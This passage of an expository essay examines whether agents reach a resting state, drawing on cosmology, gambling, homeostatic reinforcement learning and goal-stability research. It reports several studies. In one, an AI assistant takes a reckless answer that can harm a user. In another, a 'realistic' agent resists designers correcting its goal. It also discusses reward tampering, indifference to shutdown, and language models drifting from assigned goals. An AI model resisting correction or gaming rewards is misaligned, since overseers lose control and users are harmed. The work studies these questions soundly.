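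This objection seems decisive if dark energy stays constant. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) cites Dyson's own later writing to support the claim that his plan fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. If dark energy is fading, the minimum temperature might fall too, and the dispute would depend on Krauss and Starkman's other objections.

One problem is that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock. A clock uses some energy, and any clock made of finitely many particles will eventually break. If everyone is asleep when it does, nobody can repair it, and the society never wakes up, even if it still has plenty of energy.

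Krauss and Starkman also argue that a finite system cannot perform infinitely many computations. A computer can in principle work without using up energy if it never erases anything, because every step is then reversible. But a computer with a finite memory, like the agent with the notepad, must eventually erase something and give off heat. Each erasure must leave it in a lower energy state. Infinitely many erasures would therefore require infinitely many energy states, which they say no finite system has.

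A society could avoid erasing by repeating the same thoughts, which is Banu's free cycle. Krauss and Starkman say this might be possible, "even nirvana", but they do not think it would count as life. An agent that valued contentment more than novelty might disagree.

It is less certain whether the number of available states is limited. *Scientific Eschatology* defends Dyson on this point, arguing that the number of possible arrangements can keep growing if a society spreads a finite amount of energy through an ever larger volume. Krauss and Starkman acknowledge that a system could expand along with the universe, but say that this would cause problems of its own. A society spread over growing distances would, for example, take longer and longer to exchange a message. *Eternal inflation, black holes, and the future of civilizations* accepts their conclusion that an eternal civilization appears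 impossible.

Even if they are right, the end could be very far off. Krauss and Starkman estimate that the available energy could support life with a metabolism like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### Waiting for a colder universe

If thinking uses less energy in the cold, an agent might do better to save its energy until the universe has cooled. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, suggest that alien civilizations are doing this now, which would explain why we don't see them. They call this *aestivation*, the word for an animal's sleep through a hot summer.

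Sandberg and colleagues base their argument on *Landauer's limit*, which says that erasing one bit of information by releasing heat into surroundings at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. The sky is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, so one joule can erase at most about 4 × 10²² bits. If dark energy stays constant, the sky will reach its final temperature in about 1.4 trillion years, and a joule could then erase about 10³⁰ times as many. They calculate that the energy in the Earth's mass would then power more computation than the energy of the whole observable universe could today.

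The agent eventually has a reason to stop waiting because the universe has a minimum temperature. If the universe kept cooling forever, the agent could always gain by waiting longer, like Hutter's agent that never claims its reward. Once the temperature stops falling, waiting has no further benefit, and slow decay threatens the agent's equipment.

An aestivating civilization would be inactive for a trillion years to save its resources for later use, not because it had reached its highest-ranked state. It would probably have to guard those resources. Sandberg and colleagues add that a civilization with bounded utility might not need to expand first, because the matter near its home could eventually be enough to satisfy it.

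In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), Bennett, Hanson and Riedel object that the agent doesn't have to release its heat into the sky. Suppose it has a hot tank of water and a cold one. An ideal engine running between them can power the erasure of bits and put the resulting disorder into the cold tank until both tanks are at the same temperature. The number of bits erased doesn't depend on the temperature of the sky, so the agent loses nothing by starting today.

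Waiting helps only after the tanks have reached the same temperature, when the agent has to use the difference between them and the sky. Bennett and colleagues show that the number of bits it can then erase is proportional to

*r* − 1 − ln *r*,

where *r* is the temperature of the tanks divided by the temperature of the sky. If the tanks are 10 times as hot as the sky, this is about 6.7. If the agent keeps the tanks insulated until the sky is 10 times colder, *r* is 100 and the result is about 94.4, so it can erase 14 times as many bits.

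But a civilization has no reason to wait yet, because the universe is full of unused temperature differences. Bennett and colleagues conclude that it should wait only after it has taken control of all the matter it can reach and used up the temperature differences within that matter. Until then, it has a reason to expand, since even lukewarm matter can absorb disorder. They caution that both their model and the one they attribute to Sandberg and colleagues leave out features of the real expanding universe.

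This criticism is strong, but it concerns when an agent should use its resources, not whether they last. If erasing a bit always uses at least a fixed amount of a finite supply, the agent can erase only finitely many bits. After that, it must either stop or repeat itself without erasing anything.

### Losing everything on a bet

An agent can also lose its resources long before it would have used them up. Suppose it can repeatedly bet all its wealth, with a 51 per cent chance of doubling it and a 49 per cent chance of losing it. If its utility equals its wealth, each bet raises its expected utility by 2 per cent, so it accepts.

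| Rounds | Chance of still having anything | Wealth if it wins every time | Expected wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 2 | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 32 | 1.10 |
| 10 | 0.12% | 1,024 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 0.00014% | 1,048,576 | 1.49 |

After 20 rounds, the agent's expected wealth has risen by 49 per cent, but its chance of having anything left is about 1.4 in a million. All of that expected wealth comes from the case in which the agent still has something, which would be about a million times what it started with.

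In an interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried a version of this bet, with a 51 per cent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 per cent chance of losing everything. Bankman-Fried accepted, assuming that a second Earth would double the total value. When Cowen suggested that repeated bets would end in nonexistence, Bankman-Fried replied that they might instead lead to an enormously valuable existence.

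With a fixed number of rounds, the best plan for this agent is to bet every time. With endless rounds, it has no best plan, because stopping after one more bet always has a higher expected value than stopping now. If it never stops for that reason, it is certain to lose everything. The size of the stakes causes this ruin. The agent's resources could have lasted forever if it had refused to bet, and would have grown if it had won.

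### What a ceiling changes

Now suppose there is only enough matter for a wealth of 1,000. An agent that has won nine times has 512. Another win would bring it only to 1,000, and 51 per cent of 1,000 is 510, which is less than it already has, so it stops.

The agent makes the best choice at every step, yet it reaches the point where the ceiling ends the betting only about once in 428 attempts. Otherwise it ends with nothing. A highest-ranked state exists here, but the agent never reaches it, even when it is lucky.

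A ceiling on utility can help much sooner. Suppose the agent's utility from wealth *w* is *w*/(1 + *w*), which rises towards 1. At a wealth of 1, its utility is 0.5. The first bet offers a 51 per cent chance of a utility of 2/3, for an expected utility of only 0.34, so the agent refuses it. A very poor agent with the same utility function would still accept, because utility is almost proportional to wealth when wealth is very low. It would keep betting until it had either more than about 0.02 or nothing.

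An agent can avoid this kind of ruin even if its utility has no upper limit. For example, an agent with logarithmic utility never bets everything, because total loss is infinitely bad for it. If it could choose its stake, it would bet 2 per cent of its wealth each time. Its wealth would typically double about every 3,500 rounds, and it would never lose everything as long as it could keep dividing its money into smaller amounts.

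### Agents that can go bankrupt

Even an agent that only wants the highest total reward can become more cautious or more reckless when its budget might run out. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025) study this in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* using a *survival bandit*. A bandit is a repeated choice between actions with uncertain rewards, like choosing between slot machines. In the survival version, the agent starts with a budget that grows with its rewards and shrinks with its losses. The agent knows the odds and has a fixed number of rounds, but must stop if its budget reaches zero.

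Bankruptcy ends an agent's chance to earn more, which is a reason for caution. But it also limits the agent's losses, so it can make gambling more attractive. An agent with 10 left can lose only 10, even if the damage comes to 100. Which effect is stronger depends on how much the agent has and how many rounds are left.

| | Few rounds left | Many rounds left |
|---|---|---|
| Small budget | Tends to be reckless | Tends to be cautious |
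| Large budget | Takes the highest average reward | Takes the highest average reward |

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove versions of these results under stated conditions. A budget is certainly large enough if it can cover the largest possible loss in every remaining round.

In one of their examples, an AI assistant helps a person whose patience is its budget. The assistant can choose between three replies:

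- It can ask for more detail, which always earns 1.
- It can give a moderate answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.9 and loses 20 otherwise.
- It can give a very detailed answer, which earns 10 with probability 0.95 and loses 100 otherwise.

The average rewards are 1, 7 and 4.5, so the moderate answer is best if losses count in full. But if the assistant has one round left and a budget of 10, it cannot lose more than 10. The averages become 1, 8 and 9, so it gives the very detailed answer, and the person may suffer the full loss of 100.

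Raising the penalty for that outcome to 1,000 would change nothing, because the assistant would still lose only 10. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that the designer must instead raise the reward for an action that cannot lead to the bad outcome. Here, asking for more detail would have to earn more than 9. If every action could lead to the bad outcome, the designer might be unable to prevent it by changing the rewards. Giving the assistant more rounds to plan for can also make it more careful, because it has more to lose if the person leaves.

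Their other main example is a game with two coins. The silver coin always pays $1, while the gold coin wins or loses $10 with equal chances. The gold coin is worse on average, but a player with $1 can lose only that dollar. With three rounds, starting with gold gives an expected final wealth of $6.875, compared with $6.50 for silver. With ten rounds, starting with gold gives $10, compared with $11 for silver. The player has the same goal in both games, but risks its last dollar only in the three-round game.

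Jarne Ornia and colleagues gave this game to five language models available in 2025. Three were reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In the three-round game, all three chose gold when told to take as much time as they needed, and silver when told to answer quickly. The other two models chose silver. All five chose silver in the ten-round game.

The reasoning models' choices match the theory. Two of the models correctly calculated the values of $6.875 and $6.50, while the third, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose gold without showing a calculation. Jarne Ornia and colleagues describe the test as qualitative. With few models and one game, the test shows that a model can find the reckless strategy, but not how often models would use it when real resources are at stake.

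## What if the agent's goals change over time?

An agent whose goals change over time may never settle in one state, or it may adopt a goal that lets it settle in any state. Much depends on what "change" means. A shopkeeper who loses interest in shopkeeping and takes up painting has replaced one goal with another. She hasn't replaced a goal if she wants her shop open on weekdays and closed on Sundays, or if she wants lunch only because she skipped breakfast.

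### Goals that mention the time

We can write the shopkeeper's timetable as a utility function *u*(*s*, *t*), where *s* is the state of the shop and *t* is the day. Utility is 1 for an open shop on Monday, 0 for an open shop on Sunday and 1 for a closed shop on Sunday. This goal isn't stationary, because it ranks "open" and "closed" differently on different days, but the rule itself never changes. On Saturday she has no reason to drop her preference for closing on Sunday, since her rule already includes it.

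With *n* states and *T* days there are *nT* pairs of state and day, so at least one pair has the highest utility. If time never ends, there are infinitely many pairs, and there may be no best one even in a universe with a single state. For example, if the utility of that state on day *t* is 1 − 1/*t*, every day is better than the one before, so no day is best. But this universe has only one possible history, so that history is the best one, and the lack of a best day makes no difference to what an agent should do.

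When there are many possible histories, discounting can guarantee a best one even if rewards depend on the date. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) lets the utility of each step depend on everything that has happened so far, including how many steps have passed. With discounting, a best plan still exists if each step's utility lies between 0 and 1 and the agent has finitely many possible actions and observations at each step.

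An agent that doesn't discount still has a best long-run plan if its goals change on a repeating timetable. We can add the day of the week to the shop's state, which turns two states into fourteen, and then treat the problem as an ordinary finite Markov decision process. The shopkeeper's best plan is to open and close the shop every week forever. With a different timetable, such as "be home by six and stay there", she would eventually settle in one state permanently.

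### A machine that goes in circles

In an online discussion, someone proposed a machine with three memory states that always tries to go from A to B, from B to C and from C to A. No ranking of the three states fits this behaviour, because B would have to rank above A, C above B, and A above C, which would put A above itself.

A ranking of moves does fit. The machine has nine possible moves, three from each state, if we count staying put as a move. We can give 1 to the three moves it prefers and 0 to the other six. The highest possible utility is then 1 per step, and the machine gets it by going around the circle forever, not by resting in any state.

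The machine's goal depends on the state its past has left it in, as a person's appetite does, and not on a timetable. Suppose it starts at A and someone holds it there for one step. A timetable of "B at step 1, C at step 2" would now send it to C, but its goal is still to go to B.

### Hunger

*Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) describes an animal's internal state by quantities such as its temperature and blood sugar. Each quantity has an ideal level, or *setpoint*. The animal's *drive* measures how far its internal state is from the setpoints, and its reward for an action is how much the action reduces the drive.

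For example, suppose drive is the square of how many units of food the animal lacks. If it lacks 4 units, eating one reduces its drive from 16 to 9, a reward of 7. If it lacks only 1 unit, eating one brings a reward of 1. If it lacks nothing, eating one more brings a reward of −1. The animal may therefore prefer eating to sleeping in the morning and the reverse after lunch, although its goal of staying near the setpoint hasn't changed. A complete description of the world includes how full the animal's stomach is, so a utility function on states can represent this goal.

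This seems to favour the six steps, because the setpoint is a best internal state and the animal stops eating when it gets there. In Keramati and Gutkin's simulation, thirsty animals press a key for water and stop once they reach the setpoint.

But needs return after they are met. Suppose an animal's energy falls by 1 unit an hour, a meal adds 4, and the setpoint is 0. If it eats every four hours, its hourly energy levels can be 2, 1, 0 and −1, which puts it an average of 1 unit from the setpoint. No plan does better, because the energy levels in any four consecutive hours leave four different remainders when divided by 4, so their distances from 0 are at least 0, 1, 1 and 2 in some order. The best plan is therefore a cycle that passes through the setpoint once every four hours. If the animal could instead eat 1 unit every hour, it could stay at the setpoint, but only for as long as it kept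 eating.

In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained simulated four-legged animals that need red and blue food. In the basic version, each nutrient falls by 0.00015 per step and a ball of food restores 0.1. An animal dies if either nutrient gets more than 1 unit above or below its setpoint. An animal that starts at the setpoints and never eats dies after about 6,700 steps. To keep its levels steady, it needs a ball of each colour about every 667 steps, or 90 of each over a full run of 60,000 steps.

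An animal may also have reason to act while it is at its setpoint. Keramati and Gutkin discuss an experiment in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the cue came without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. In Keramati and Gutkin's model, this response maximizes reward because it prevents a larger deviation later. Step 5 leaves out this reason to act, since it rests on the assumption that an agent in its best state has nothing to prepare for.

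Keramati and Gutkin also prove that, with discounting, the plan that maximizes an animal's total reward is the one that minimizes its total discounted drive. If *D*ₜ is the drive at step *t* and *γ* is the discount factor, the total reward is

(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + *γ*(*D*₁ − *D*₂) + *γ*²(*D*₂ − *D*₃) + …

Collecting the terms gives

*D*₀ − (1 − *γ*)(*D*₁ + *γD*₂ + *γ*²*D*₃ + …).

The starting drive *D*₀ is fixed, so the animal can raise its total reward only by lowering its later drives. Without discounting, 1 − *γ* is 0 and this incentive disappears. Over any fixed period, the rewards then add up to the starting drive minus the final drive, so an animal that starves for a month and recovers on the last day earns the same total reward as one that was never hungry. Keramati and Gutkin conclude that animals must discount future rewards to stay healthy. This conclusion depends on their definition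 of reward, because an animal that minimized its average drive would avoid the month of starvation without discounting.

Such an animal can still die, even though death is the outcome furthest from what its drives favour. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) describes a body as *vulnerable* if poor condition makes it harder to look after. For example, a hungry wolf hunts badly, which makes it hungrier. The wolf may keep recovering above some level of energy but decline until it dies below that level, which would make death an attractor.

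### Does novelty run out?

Boredom also makes an agent's wants depend on its past. In *In Praise of Boredom*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, counts boredom among the most important human qualities, along with sympathy and consciousness. He argues that people value novelty for its own sake, and that an activity is novel if it teaches them something they didn't already know. Slightly changing the colour of a video game's pixels doesn't make it novel. He accepts repetition in basic processes such as breathing and in very general ones such as thinking, but thinks people should seek novelty in what lies between.

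A rational agent doesn't have to want novelty. Yudkowsky points out that an AI that only wants paperclips would look for better methods while the search was worthwhile, then use the best one over and over without getting bored. Some commenters doubt that even all people want novelty, since many happily play the same racing game thousands of times.

Suppose an agent does value novelty, and gets 1 unit of utility the first time it sees each state of the world. With *N* possible states, it can get at most *N* units. A lock with three dials of ten digits has 1,000 settings, so an agent that tries a new one every day runs out in less than three years. After that, no setting is better than any other, and the agent has no reason to act. The six steps are right that this agent eventually stops, but it stops because it has run out of new states, not because it has found the best one.

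An agent that values new *sequences* of states has far more to explore. There are about 3.8 × 10²¹ tunes of twenty notes if each note can have any of twelve pitches. Playing them all at one per second would take about 120 trillion years, and longer tunes would add even more. But most of these tunes would sound much like others. If only one in a billion billion taught the listener something new, she could hear all of those in just over an hour. How long novelty lasts therefore depends heavily on what counts as a repeat.

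Even if tunes can be of any length, a finite agent can't keep recognizing new ones forever. If its memory has *M* possible states, it can tell apart at most *M* pasts, so it must eventually forget something and may then enjoy an old tune as if it were new. In a closed, reversible universe with finitely many states, any record of the past must also eventually disappear, because the universe returns to its earlier states.

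Old things can also become interesting again without being forgotten. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay suggests that interest regenerates, so someone who eats strawberries every six months may not enjoy them less each time. If every dish regains its full appeal after six months, a person who knows about 180 dishes can eat a different one each day and never get bored. Her best plan is a cycle she can repeat for as long as she lives. She runs out of novelty only if she demands things she has never experienced before, or that no one has.

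Yudkowsky admits to a small fear that fully understanding intelligence would make every problem seem the same and use up all novelty. He doesn't expect this to happen, partly because a mind that can edit itself could choose not to be bored by its own workings. But that edit would change what the mind values, and it might not want to make such a change.

### Would an agent keep its goal?

*Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals*, by the blogger nostalgebraist, questions whether an advanced AI would have a single goal that nothing inside it could alter. An AI may play chess well because it has a good routine for winning at chess. A fixed goal governing that routine, such as "maximize paperclips", would not explain its skill. Humans became far more capable than other apes without a fixed goal of this kind, and they often change their goals and are glad they did.

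The human example shows that an intelligent agent doesn't need a fixed goal, but it is weaker evidence about agents that can rewrite themselves, because people can hardly do that. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) explains why such agents might protect their goals. An agent that makes paperclips and is considering a switch to thumbtacks still wants paperclips while it decides. It therefore chooses the goal that it expects to lead to more paperclips, which is usually its present one.

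Even an agent whose goals keep shifting may want to stop them from shifting. Suppose that each evening someone wants to get up early the next day, but each morning she wants to sleep late. At night she may put the alarm clock across the room, and in the morning she may want to get rid of it. At both times she would be better off if her current preferences stayed as they are, but we can't infer from this which preference will prevail.

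### Three ways to judge a new goal

Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent's willingness to change its goal depends on how it evaluates the future. Their example is a chess-playing AI that discovers a bug. It can type a certain command instead of a chess move to replace its utility function with one that gives everything the highest value, 1.

Suppose the AI plays one game per step, a win is worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. With its present goal it wins 60 per cent of its games, which is worth 0.6/(1 − 0.9) = 6. After the change it would stop caring about winning and win only 5 per cent.

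| Type of agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 |

A *hedonistic* agent judges each future step by the goal it will have then, so it makes the change. An *ignorant* agent judges the future by its present goal but assumes it will keep playing as it does now, so it is indifferent to the change and might damage itself by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its present goal, but it predicts how the change would affect its play, so it keeps its goal.

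*Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had argued that an agent will not modify its utility function, but it assumed that the agent modifies itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues drop this assumption. They prove that if a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, any modified version of it will also act optimally by its original goal. The agent can still change its code in some ways, such as to make itself faster.

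The theorem assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it and how. It also doesn't rule out the chess AI tampering with the chessboard program to receive rewards for games it hasn't won. "Safe" here means safe for the original goal. If the designers made a mistake in that goal, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to fix it.

Whether an agent can come to rest depends on its type. The hedonistic agent's new goal ranks every state equally high, so it can stop anywhere. Everitt and colleagues think that it might care only about surviving to enjoy its utility, or might not care whether anyone shuts it down. Which of these happens probably depends on whether the new utility function still assigns 1 after shutdown or the agent counts shutdown as 0. The realistic agent rests only if its original goal allowed it to. The ignorant agent could end up with almost any policy, including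 one that destroys it.

### When changing a goal helps to achieve it

An agent that judges everything by its present goal may still decide to give that goal up. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing either button makes pressing the other one its only goal. The agent could keep its present goal by pressing only the right button, but then it would never press the left. Pressing the left button now serves its present goal better, even though it changes that goal, because the agent will then alternate between the buttons and press the left one in five of its next ten presses.

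This doesn't contradict the theorem about realistic agents, which assumes that an agent can choose its action and its next goal separately. Such an agent would press the left button and keep its goal. Gallow also finds that if we pick an agent's desires at random, instrumental reasoning gives it some bias towards preserving them, though the button case is an exception.

Miller and colleagues describe a more realistic exception, in which an agent changes its goal so that others will trust it. Suppose Alice can give a paperclip-making AI enough wire for 10 paperclips if it promises to return enough for 3. Once the AI has the wire, returning any would reduce the number of paperclips it can make. Alice expects it to keep all the wire, so she refuses. If the AI could visibly change its utility function to heavily penalize breaking promises, Alice would agree, and the AI would make 7 paperclips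 instead of none. This works only if Alice can see enough of the AI's utility function to know that the change is real.

In a speculative story that introduces the argument, thousands of powerful AIs compete so fiercely that each must keep giving up parts of its original goal to survive. They all end up with nearly the same utility function, which is almost entirely suited to survival. The drift in this story is away from death, and constant competition leaves the AIs no time to rest.

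Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent can even abandon a goal for no benefit without being irrational about means and ends. Suppose someone wants to run a marathon in May and drops the goal in April. She hasn't missed the race when she drops the goal, and she no longer has the goal when she misses the race, so she never fails to take the means to a goal she has.

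The argument depends on what she wanted in April. If she wanted to run the marathon even if she later stopped caring about it, she could foresee in April that dropping the goal would keep her from running it. A realistic agent counts that as a loss. Southan, Ward and Semler may still be right that rationality doesn't require every agent to be realistic in this sense. To predict whether an agent will keep its goal, we need to know how it actually makes decisions.

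### Where changing goals lead

If an agent's goals can change, but some goals would lead it to prevent further changes, it may eventually get stuck with one of those. Suppose an agent has a 1 per cent chance each year of adopting a goal that it will then never give up. The chance that it has done so is about 63 per cent after 100 years and 99.3 per cent after 500. Such a goal is like an absorbing state, but the agent's behaviour need not settle when its goal does, because the permanent goal could be "keep changing the lamp" as easily as "keep the lamp bright".

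An agent may also lose a goal that it would have chosen to keep. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) tested language models that managed a simulated hedge fund with the goal of maximizing profits. Recent models mostly kept the goal when researchers pressured them to abandon it. But when a model was given a record of a weaker model that had already drifted from the goal, it often drifted too and didn't return to the goal. Everitt and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover this kind of change, because it considers only changes that an agent makes to itself through its own choices.

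Even rare accidents of this kind would prevent a self-protecting goal from being permanent. If the agent in the example also had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of losing such a goal, it would have one about 91 per cent of the time in the long run.
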